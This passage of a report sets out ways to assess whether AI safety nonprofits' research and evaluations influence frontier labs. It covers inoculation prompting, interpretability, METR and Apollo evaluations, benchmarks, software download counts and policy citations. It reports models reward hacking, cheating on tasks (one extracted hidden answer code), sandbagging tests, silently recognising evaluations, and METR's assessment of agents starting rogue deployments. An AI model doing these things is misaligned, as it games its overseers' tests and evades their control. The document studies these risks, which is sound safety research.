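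According to the LessWrong post that introduced both papers, the two groups coordinated the release and agreed to use the name "inoculation prompting", which Tan's group had proposed. Anthropic now uses that name in its own documents, which is real uptake of a nonprofit-led group's work. Anthropic may have described the practice in other words before October 2025, so an assessor should also search for phrases such as "framing reward hacking as acceptable". Related research uses the names "recontextualization" and "preventative steering".

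CLR was asking donors for $400,000, but it describes its role fairly cautiously. It writes that it "led work on inoculation prompting" and that concurrent and follow-up research by Anthropic found the method effective. It doesn't claim that Anthropic took the method from CLR, and it doesn't mention that Anthropic uses it to train Claude. A nonprofit's account of its own work can therefore leave out strong evidence as well as exaggerate weak evidence.

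The method itself reaches the top of the scale at Anthropic. Judged by these documents, Tan and colleagues' paper reaches only the level of citation, and the finding by Betley and colleagues reaches the level of an in-house test. CLR could fairly tell a funder that a frontier lab uses a method CLR helped to develop and name, but not that the lab adopted it because of CLR's paper. Whether Anthropic would have arrived at the method without any nonprofit research is a separate question.

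The size of the benefit is also unknown. On coding tasks chosen because earlier models often cheated on them, the system card gives a cheating rate of 14 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 and zero for Opus 4.5. On tasks designed to be impossible, the rate fell from 80 to 55 per cent. The introduction of inoculation prompting can't explain these differences, because Anthropic says it was already using the method before Opus 4.1. Anthropic also presents the method mainly as a way to stop cheating from spreading into other misbehaviour, which these rates don't measure. A better test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the prompts and one without, and compare their behaviour on other tasks.

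This evidence is about one company. OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment shows interest in the problem but does not show that OpenAI uses this remedy.

### Interpretability at the conferences and in the labs

Anthropic used inoculation prompting to train Claude before there was a paper on it to cite. Interpretability, by contrast, was the largest safety subfield in the conference study, yet two leading labs have moved away from its most ambitious goal of fully explaining how a neural network produces its behaviour.

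In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described how their team at Google DeepMind had shifted over the previous year from reverse-engineering models to what they called pragmatic interpretability. They now choose a problem that matters for safety, look for a measurable task that stands in for it, and judge a method by whether it helps with that task. Much of this work isn't mechanistic interpretability in the older sense. A simple method, such as reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, is good enough if it works.

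The team had already posted negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into many features, in the hope that each will have a meaning people can recognise. These results gave the team reason to doubt that understanding a model's parts would by itself produce useful tools.

One reader who replied to the post disagreed with the reasoning behind the change, arguing that choosing research by its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their work would change the world. This is a reasonable objection to judging a whole field by what labs use today, though it doesn't make present use any harder to measure. A funder who accepts it has to be willing to pay for research that labs may not adopt for many years.

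Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team would focus on work likely to help safety immediately or within six to 18 months. One reason was that models increasingly solve tasks without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving tasks this way than earlier Claude models. The team also needed to investigate real incidents, in which the central question is often what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had also proved difficult.

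Labs still have uses for interpretability despite both announcements. Anthropic used sparse autoencoders in its release audit of Claude Opus 4.5, around the time Google DeepMind's team published its change of direction. Staff inspected the ten features whose activity had grown most between stages of training, and tracked others related to deception and to awareness of being tested. They also suppressed the model's internal signs of that awareness to see how it would behave. Some results were hard to interpret. For example, features related to storytelling had become more active in tests of harmful behaviour. Anthropic suggested that the model might be treating those tests as fiction, but could not tell.

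For its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic added a tool that describes the model's internal states in plain text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the method, which trains one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. The tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

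A frontier lab has adopted interpretability for testing its models, but it is less clear how much the lab drew on the hundreds of conference papers. Every author on the natural language autoencoders paper lists Anthropic as their affiliation, and the tool was used in an audit before the paper came out. To connect outside research with the tool, an assessor would have to read what the paper cites for each part of the method or ask its authors what they relied on.

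Outside ideas do reach frontier labs, sometimes by routes that citation indexes miss. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of Anthropic's "Jacobian lens", a technique for reading the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The new version incorporates an improvement from the R-lens, a method its developers had posted on LessWrong, and the update links to that post. Ayonrinde led the project as an Anthropic fellow, and the group released its code and a demonstration on an open Qwen model. The work is a replication with extensions, and the update does not indicate that Anthropic uses the new lens when releasing Claude.

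Comparing inoculation prompting with interpretability is slightly unfair, since one is a single technique and the other is a large field. Most individual interpretability methods and most individual training methods might look unused. Still, inoculation prompting has practical advantages that many interpretability methods lack. A lab can try it by editing its prompts, without extra data, access to the model's internals or changes to how tasks are scored. These advantages may predict adoption better than the number of papers on a subject, although one case can't establish that.

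### Work that labs do not publish

An assessor can infer little from a lab's silence about a method, as Anthropic's handling of inoculation prompting shows. In its October 2025 blog post, Anthropic listed as a limitation that the experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, and said future work could study similar techniques in reinforcement learning. Anthropic was already using the method in reinforcement learning to train Claude, but it didn't mention this in the post and described the practice in a system card a month later. Someone who had read only the blog post would have placed the method at the in-house test level or lower.

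Such gaps have ordinary causes. A method that works after a few days of adjustment seldom leads to a paper, and engineers have products to ship. A Google DeepMind researcher wrote in 2024 that work on putting safety techniques into practice usually goes unpublished. In October 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team introduced a set of short updates by saying that some were minor points it was "unlikely to ever write a paper about". That statement concerns research notes more than production work, but it shows how much even a team that publishes often can leave out of its papers.

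Labs also withhold details for security reasons. When Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, it did not name the organisations involved and gave less detail than usual, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Labs have a similar reason not to describe a safeguard that attackers could evade if they knew how it worked.

Surveys of published research can't correct for this. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams reviewed 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The survey is a useful record of what the labs chose to publish in those years, but it predates emergent misalignment and both labs' changes of direction on interpretability. Delaney, Guest and Williams recognised that companies may keep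 some research private for good reasons, so they considered the companies' incentives to work on each topic as well as the number of papers on it.

Disclosure has improved in places, sometimes long after the event. Anthropic later explained on its research blog that nearly all the harmlessness training environments for its Claude 4 models were chats in which the model had no tools. Adding tools to those environments, even ones that did not help with the request, substantially reduced misbehaviour when the model worked as an agent. Such accounts help assessors because they describe production training rather than a separate experiment, but they are selective, since the company decides which lessons to share.

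A short calculation shows how much a fruitless search should change an assessor's mind. Let *p* be the probability, before searching, that a lab has adopted a method. Let *d* be the chance that an adopted method would leave a public trace that the search would find. If the search finds nothing, and assuming that it never produces a false trace, the probability of adoption becomes:

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*]

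Suppose *p* is 30 per cent. If labs disclose so little that *d* is only 40 per cent, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 20 per cent. If *d* were 90 per cent, finding nothing would lower it to about 4 per cent. These figures are invented, but the value of *d* matters more than how carefully the assessor reads the few available documents.

The assessor can estimate *d* by asking lab staff about a handful of methods they are free to discuss and checking how many of the adopted ones appear in public documents. Staff will probably find it easiest to discuss methods that are already public, so the estimate is likely to be too high. For each method, the assessor should record the documents searched and the date. If the search finds nothing, the assessor should write "no public evidence of adoption" instead of "not adopted". The search is worth repeating after the lab publishes its next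 system card.

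## Measuring reuse of tests, benchmarks and software

Labs also use ready-made nonprofit work. A nonprofit's staff may evaluate a new model, the lab may run a nonprofit's benchmark, or its engineers may install a nonprofit's software. For evaluations and benchmarks, the assessor needs to find out whether any decision depended on the result. The harder problem with software is finding out how many people use it and for what.

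### Whose models METR and Apollo have tested

METR lists its evaluation reports on a page called *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. The list has 15 entries from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced twelve in partnership with the developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic. It produced the other three, on DeepSeek and Qwen models, without any company's involvement.

METR's list leaves out some of its work. OpenAI has discussed a METR evaluation of GPT-5.4 that is not on the list, and METR names Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. An assessor should therefore check the evaluator's list against the labs' system cards.

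METR accepts no payment for evaluations, but if a lab ended the relationship, METR would lose free model access that it also uses for its other research.

Apollo Research specialises in testing for deceptive behaviour, and labs have used it alongside many other testers. In *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed at least nine outside testers for one developer's model. Four were nonprofits at the time: METR, Apollo, FAR.AI and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. Three were companies and two were government bodies. METR tested for automated AI research, self-replication and sabotage, and Apollo tested for covert and deceptive actions.

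Apollo became a company in January 2026 and now also sells tools for monitoring AI agents. Its first target customers are companies that lead in building or using agents, which could include the labs it evaluates. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An assessor should record such ties for each evaluation, because METR's rule against payment does not apply to other evaluators.

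METR's own work ranges from brief document reviews to assessments that draw on extensive confidential data:

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | What the company could do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report on four developers, February to March | Each developer's most capable internal model, its raw reasoning, and information on internal use | Redact its own confidential information or leave the project, but not block the report |
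| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The final model, a version without safeguards, raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire | Review and approve it |
| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto or redact it |
| Assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic, November | The internal risk report and extensive other confidential data | Redact confidential information |

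Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that they had not changed any conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

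METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but could not make them very hard to shut down.

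METR acknowledges that any company could withdraw from that project without METR disclosing it, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also wrote that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. One reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That seems right as long as evaluation is voluntary, and it is a reason not to treat a long list of partnerships as a measure of influence.

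### Whether a result changed a decision

When a system card describes an outside evaluation, the result may have delayed the release, led to a new safeguard, or had no effect beyond being reported in the card.

The best evidence comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. They classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks.

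Of those, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86 per cent), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a definite step, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly attributed it to the finding.

The 86 per cent figure probably overstates how often companies did nothing. If a lab quietly fixed a fault, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, the study counted that as no documented response. The figure could also err in the other direction, because a lab might credit an evaluator for a fix it had already planned. It also combines nonprofits with governments and universities, so it does not show how often companies responded to nonprofits alone.

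A study of adverse findings leaves out reassuring results, which can also affect decisions. A lab may release a model partly because an outside nonprofit found no sign of a dangerous ability. The nonprofit's work would then have mattered a great deal, even though an assessor would find no change to the model.

The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard this is to establish from public documents. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

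| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Its post does not mention any change OpenAI made because of the evaluation. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that METR's judgement agreed with a decision to release the model, but not that it influenced one.

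METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have been more critical. In a May 2026 review, METR judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Such a revision would be a real result, but only a change to a document, months after Anthropic wrote it.

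In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold, and thought the models had plausibly already crossed it. If Anthropic later changes how it measures that threshold, or applies the associated safeguards sooner, an assessor can ask staff whether METR's review was the reason.

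Timing can rule out some claims of influence. The assessor should establish when the lab received the result, when it decided to release the model, and what it had said it would do if the result was bad. If the lab received the result after deciding to release the model, the evaluation could have affected only later models. Companies' survey answers may help fill gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), for example, includes six questions for companies about external testing before release.

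### How access limits what an evaluation can show

An evaluator who has only a few days with a model and can see only its answers may miss dangerous behaviour. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels of access to make such limits easier to describe. The levels combine access to the model with information about it.

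| Level | Access to the model | Information from the lab | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | "Black-box": send prompts and read outputs, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | "Grey-box": also see some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible words | Substantial | A large jump in capabilities |
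| AL3 | "White-box": see all internals and train the model further | Comprehensive | A step-change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result |

The time allowed is a separate part of the proposal and can range from no time before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

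Limited access mainly produces false negatives, in which the evaluator fails to find a dangerous ability that exists. A model's safeguards may block a request that the model could otherwise carry out, which lowers its score and leads the evaluator to underestimate the ability. Limits on how many prompts the evaluator can send make rare behaviour easy to miss. If a model sabotages one task in 200, an evaluator who runs 100 tasks has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no sabotage (0.995 to the power of 100). With 1,000 tasks, the chance is below 1 per cent.

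More access can also reduce false alarms, because evaluators have time to rerun a test and check whether a fault in their setup caused the result. But labs have to protect their trade secrets and spend staff time supporting the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues argue that labs can manage these problems with methods from other industries, such as supervised document rooms and a dedicated contact person.

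Under this scheme, METR had only black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol, although that access was unusually good because it included the raw reasoning and a version without safeguards. If OpenAI had meant its release decision to depend on the evaluation, the proposal would call for much deeper access. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Some risks also arise before a final model exists to test. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo points out that a misaligned model could cause harm while only the lab's staff are using it. The risk also depends on a company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators cannot test by questioning the model. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it offers such evaluations, but METR's risk report on four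 developers examined internal use for similar reasons.

In September 2026, frontier labs committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. That month, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least quarterly. In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team such access.

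Apollo's pilot at OpenAI shows why the assessor should record both the access an evaluator was promised and the access it received. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, examining training, evaluations and internal use for attempts by models to subvert their own or their successors' alignment. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the limits of its work.

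Within three weeks, Apollo used its right to discuss its access. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research as saying that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the concern that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. The dispute is unresolved, and readers know about it only because Apollo had secured that right.

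### What the labs say makes outside testing useful

The labs want outside tests mainly as a check on their own work. In its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that outside assessments can confirm a developer's safety claims, add methodological independence and supply expertise. It expects them to complement developers' internal tests. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to see the confidential evidence and report reasoned conclusions.

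OpenAI gives the most practical account in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which asks evaluators to state exactly which claim they are testing. The claim may be about the most a model can do, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with other models. Each claim needs a different *harness*, OpenAI's word for the prompts, tools and memory around a model during a test. Using the same simple harness for every model makes comparisons fair but can understate what each model can do.

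Test scores also depend on how much computing a model is allowed to use. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI wants evaluators to state that a score from such a test is a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

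OpenAI also asks evaluators to look for misleading results. When METR evaluated GPT-5.4, the first estimate of its time horizon was about 13 hours. People then read the model's work, found that some of its successes came from cheating, and reduced the estimate to about six hours.

Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when high scores might block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly. But in 52 per cent of these samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. Someone who saw only the answers would have trusted the good result too much. METR and Apollo have had access to OpenAI models' reasoning since GPT-5.

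OpenAI's advice is mostly sound, and a nonprofit that follows it will probably produce tests that labs find easier to use. But the advice focuses on what evaluators should do and does not commit OpenAI to any particular response to a bad result. An assessor judging a nonprofit's usefulness to labs should ask lab staff for an example of something they learned from an outside test that their own tests had missed.

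### Benchmarks in system cards and safety frameworks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so a lab can run one without contacting the people who made it. The lab's documents are therefore the best place to look for evidence of use. For each outside test, the assessor should record who made it, who ran it, and whether a threshold or decision depends on the score.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against STREAM, a framework for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk. It covered these three because their documentation was among the most detailed. The table below draws on the same reports and adds xAI's risk management framework and its model card for Grok 4, both from August 2025. The labs have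 since released newer models, so the entries from these documents illustrate the method and are not a guide to current practice. The last three rows come from evaluations in 2026.

| Test | Made by | Run by | What depended on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nonprofit** | | | |
| Virology questions, including the Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio, with partners | OpenAI (o3), Anthropic (Claude 4), xAI (Grok 4) | One of several inputs to a judgement about biological risk |
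| **Nonprofit and company** | | | |
| WMDP, on knowledge useful for weapons | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, with academics | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro), xAI (Grok 4) | One of several inputs |
| MASK, on lying under pressure | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | xAI (Grok 4) | A release criterion: the model must lie less than half the time |
| **University** | | | |
| StrongREJECT, on resistance to jailbreaks | Researchers at UC Berkeley | OpenAI (o3) | One measure of how well safeguards work |
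| **Outside evaluations in 2026** | | | |
| Time horizon | METR, a nonprofit | METR (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Little, since METR did not consider the measurement robust |
| Deliberate underperformance | Apollo, by then a company | Apollo (GPT-5.5) | No decision named in OpenAI's playbook |
| Attack on cyber safeguards | UK AI Security Institute, a government body | The institute (GPT-5.5) | No decision named in OpenAI's playbook |

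Several labs used tests of biological knowledge from nonprofits. Writing good questions in this area takes specialists whom AI companies may not employ. Only MASK had a published pass mark. It first measures what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief when a prompt gives it a reason to lie.

xAI adopted MASK by the definition used here, because it made the score a release criterion. The criterion was very lenient, though, since a model that lied in 49 per cent of cases would have passed. To judge whether MASK restrained xAI, the assessor would need to know whether any version failed and what xAI did next. Thresholds can also change between editions of a framework, so the audit should give the edition's date.

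The table separates nonprofit tests from others, but a nonprofit and a company developed WMDP and MASK together. A count of "nonprofit benchmarks" would therefore change by two depending on whether the assessor included them. The rules for dividing credit for papers also work for benchmarks.

An audit of only a lab's newest system card can miss tests that still support a decision. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic relied partly on the claim that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, an earlier model it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Some of the relevant evidence may therefore be in Fable 5's documents. An assessor should check the earlier documents behind such comparisons before concluding that a lab has stopped using a test.

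Labs may drop a benchmark for good reasons. Once every new model scores close to the maximum, the test can't distinguish between them, and leaked answers can make its scores meaningless. How long a benchmark was in use and whether its successor copied its design are better measures of its value than whether it appears in the latest model card.

### Downloads, dependent projects and mentions

Software reuse produces much larger counts, which are easy to misread. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a program that runs language models on many benchmarks with the same prompts and scoring. TransformerLens is a library that lets researchers read and change the activity inside an open language model as it runs.

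Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens as an independent researcher after leaving Anthropic, and later joined Google DeepMind. No nonprofit led the original work, so the library would not count as nonprofit research under the definition used here, although many nonprofit researchers use it.

Python programmers usually install these tools from the Python Package Index, a public store of software. Its download figures count how many times files are downloaded, not how many people use them. Many projects test their code automatically after every change, and each test may install every package again on a fresh machine. A team that makes 50 changes a day, tests each one on four versions of Python and stores nothing between tests would download each package 6,000 times in a 30-day month. Fifteen such teams would produce 90,000 downloads, which could be most of the total for a specialised research tool.

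Some services can exclude downloads by known mirrors, which are automatic copies of the whole store, but not those from automated testing. Tracking downloads over time helps identify the automated ones. If downloads double overnight while questions from users and mentions in papers stay the same, the most likely reason is a change in somebody's automated system.

Download counts for open models have the same weakness. EleutherAI released the Pythia models with copies saved at many points during training so that researchers could study how models develop. Hugging Face, which hosts them, bases its download counts on requests for certain files. A script that loads a small Pythia model every night can therefore keep adding to the count even if no one learns anything from it.

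*Dependent projects* are a better sign that people have built on a tool. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, shows which public projects list a package as a requirement. These include abandoned coursework and copies of other projects, so the assessor should draw a random sample and check how many are original, still active and actually use the package. The assessor can also search research papers for the tool's name. "TransformerLens" is distinctive enough to search for, but EleutherAI's program appears under several names, including "lm-eval", and some papers cite it only in a footnote or an appendix.

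A tool can be widely used for work unrelated to safety. Hugging Face used EleutherAI's program to run a well-known public ranking of open models, and developers use it to show that a new model performs well or that a smaller version has not lost much ability. Much of this reuse helps people build more capable models, and whether that is a benefit depends on the nonprofit's goals.

The assessor can estimate how much of the reuse is safety-related by reading a sample of the papers. In an invented example, 2,000 papers mention the program in their methods, and six of 100 chosen at random are about safety. The best estimate is 120 safety papers, with a Wilson interval of roughly 56 to 250. Reporting only the 2,000 would suggest much more influence on safety research than the evidence supports.

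Frontier labs are the users these counts are most likely to miss. A lab can download a package once and keep a private copy for hundreds of employees to install, which adds only one to the public download count. GitHub also omits the lab's code from its list of dependent projects if that code is private.

Labs may also have their own tools. The documentation for TransformerLens credits Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool, as the inspiration for its main features, so in this case the influence ran from a lab to outside researchers. Because Anthropic's researchers had Garcon, they had less need for the public library, and if they didn't use it, that would be weak evidence about its quality.

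When a lab publishes code with a paper, the assessor can check its list of required packages and look for copied files that keep the original licence notice. These are stronger evidence of use than download counts, but they cover only the projects the lab chose to publish. For unpublished projects, the assessor has to ask engineers which outside tools they use, whether they have modified them, and what they would use if those tools were unavailable.

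## Tracing influence on policy documents

Nonprofit research can also affect labs by influencing the rules they have to follow. Laws seldom have reference lists, and officials often learn about research in meetings. A nonprofit's most influential contribution to a law may be a web page or a comment on a draft, which academics have little reason to cite.

### Collecting and comparing the documents

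The best starting point is a particular rule, such as a duty to publish a safety framework. The assessor can then collect every version of it from bills, amendments, draft codes, official reports, consultation papers and their replies, and hearing transcripts. As with system cards, the assessor should save dated copies, because governments often replace the drafts on their websites with the final version.

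The next step is to search the reference lists and the full text for the organisation's name, its authors and its characteristic terms. The search should include former names, since METR, for example, was called ARC Evals until late 2023. METR's 2023 page describes "responsible scaling policies". Anthropic uses that term for its own policy, but OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, so searching for METR's term alone would miss both.

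The assessor then compares the wording of each draft with the earlier research. Suppose a nonprofit recommends that labs report serious incidents within 72 hours. The first draft of a code requires reports "promptly". The nonprofit replies to the consultation, and the second draft sets a limit of 72 hours. The nonprofit may have influenced the change, but the drafters may instead have copied EU data protection law, which already gives organisations 72 hours to report a data breach, or another reply may have asked for the same limit. An unusual definition that appears in both the research and the draft would be much better evidence of influence than a common time limit.

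Finally, the assessor looks for direct involvement, such as testimony, advisory posts, secondments and drafting. METR's home page lists technical assistance to the European AI Office and membership of both a US government consortium on AI safety and California's cybersecurity task force. These are useful leads, but they are easy to read too much into. For example, sitting on the task force doesn't show that METR worked on SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI.

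### What Overton covers and misses

Overton, a searchable index launched in 2019, automates part of this work by collecting policy documents and detecting the references in them. In *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed the 17.5 million documents Overton held in June 2025.

| Publisher | Share of documents | Share of these with a scholarly reference |
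|---|---|---|
| Governments | 85.7% | 4.7% |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 8.0% | 20.9% |
| Think tanks | 6.0% | 31.0% |
| Others, such as repositories | 0.3% | 68.3% |
| **All** | 100% | 7.7% |

Think tanks publish few of the documents but, by these figures, about a quarter of those that cite scholarship. Most of a nonprofit's "policy citations" may therefore come from other think tanks, so the assessor should report citations by governments separately. Documents about law had the fewest scholarly references of any topic group. The references are also very unevenly spread, with 14,633 in a single document. Szomszor and Adie's *Overton* (2022) had found a similar pattern, with more than eight million references in around 200,000 documents.

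Overton matches scholarly references by looking them up in Crossref, a registry of DOIs, the permanent identifiers that most journals give their articles. It can easily miss works without a DOI. arXiv registers its DOIs with a different agency, DataCite, so a preprint that never reached a journal or conference may go unmatched. Overton finds references to other policy documents only if it already indexes the cited document, so a report on a nonprofit's website will count only if Overton treats that nonprofit as a policy source. Overton notes on its help site that think tanks may publish both scholarly work and policy reports, so the assessor has to search for both.

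The index also has poorer coverage outside rich English-speaking countries. English documents make up 67.1 per cent of the total, and Murat and colleagues found that Asia, Africa and Latin America were underrepresented. If a Chinese standard drew on a nonprofit's ideas, the index might not show it.

It is normal for a paper to have no policy citations. Murat and colleagues describe an earlier study of 12.3 million papers from 2012 to 2018, in which only 1.12 per cent had a policy citation recorded by Altmetric, another tracking service. *Science cited in policy documents* (2024), which used Overton to examine more than 18 million papers, also found that few had been cited. Recent papers were at a disadvantage, and reviews were the most likely to be cited. Officials may learn of an experiment through a review, so it is worth checking which reviews discuss the nonprofit's work and whether any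 policy documents cite those reviews.

### Ranking the evidence

A name in a list of contributors is the weakest evidence. It shows that someone had a chance to influence the document, but not that the drafters took the advice. A citation is somewhat stronger, because it shows that a drafter knew the work and found it useful for at least one sentence. A borrowed definition or threshold is stronger still if it is distinctive and the research came first, because part of the research is then in the rule.

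A legal duty that matches a nonprofit's earlier proposal matters most, since it can change what every lab has to do. It is also the hardest to attribute, because many people have usually argued for an idea by the time it becomes law. The assessor should therefore give two ratings, one for the result's importance and one for the strength of the evidence linking it to the nonprofit. A minor clause that a nonprofit's employee provably wrote may rate low on importance and high on attribution.

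Officials may also cite a paper to support a decision they had already made. If a minister announced the 72-hour limit in January and the nonprofit's paper appeared in March, a citation in June's explanatory notes can't show that the paper led to the limit, though the paper may still have helped the minister defend it. Murat and colleagues suggest that officials also sometimes consult research without citing it in the final text. The dates of the decision and of each draft are therefore more informative than the final reference list.

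### References in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*

The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) summarises the evidence on advanced AI for governments. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It has a section on risk management practices, the subject on which one would expect policy-minded nonprofits to have the most influence.

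The count below covers the 173 works that the report first cites in that section. Under the narrowest rule, a work counts if its reference list entry names an AI safety nonprofit as author or publisher. Seven works qualify: three from METR, two from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), and one each from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and SaferAI.

| Which entries count | Entries | Share of 173 |
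|---|---|---|
| Those that name an AI safety nonprofit | 7 | 4% |
| Those, plus entries that name Partnership on AI, RAND or two general think tanks, Carnegie and CSIS | 14 | 8% |
| Those that name an AI safety nonprofit, plus papers by Jonas Freund of GovAI or Malcolm Murray of SaferAI | 19 | 11% |

Adding two people's papers more than doubles the count. No entry names GovAI, but ten entries list Freund, who leads GovAI's risk management team, as an author under the surname Schuett. To credit GovAI with these papers, the assessor would have to check where Freund worked when each paper came out and who led that paper. The figure for nonprofit staff is probably even higher, since many other authors work at nonprofits.

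The rule about first citations also matters because the section cites about 30 other works that earlier sections introduced, including at least two IAPS reports.

All seven entries under the narrowest rule concern governance or risk management, so they provide little information about technical alignment research, which appears elsewhere. The section on loss of control cites 64 works for the first time, including Redwood's paper on AI control. None of the 64 entries names a safety nonprofit, so a search by organisation would miss Redwood's paper.

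These references would also be hard to find in Overton. Five of the seven entries have no DOI, and the other two have only an arXiv DOI. In the whole section, 38 of the 173 entries give arXiv as the place of publication. The assessor could compare Overton's list of the report's references with the hand count to see how many preprints and nonprofit reports Overton misses.

Bengio and colleagues cite METR for the point that companies' safety frameworks resemble one another but differ in important details, and SaferAI for the point that the frameworks seldom set numerical limits on risk. In both cases they relied on a nonprofit to describe what companies do, which helps governments that lack the time to read a dozen frameworks. But their report makes no policy recommendations, and the countries that nominated experts did not thereby endorse the works it cites. The references are therefore evidence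 that the writers found these works useful, but they don't show that any government acted on them.

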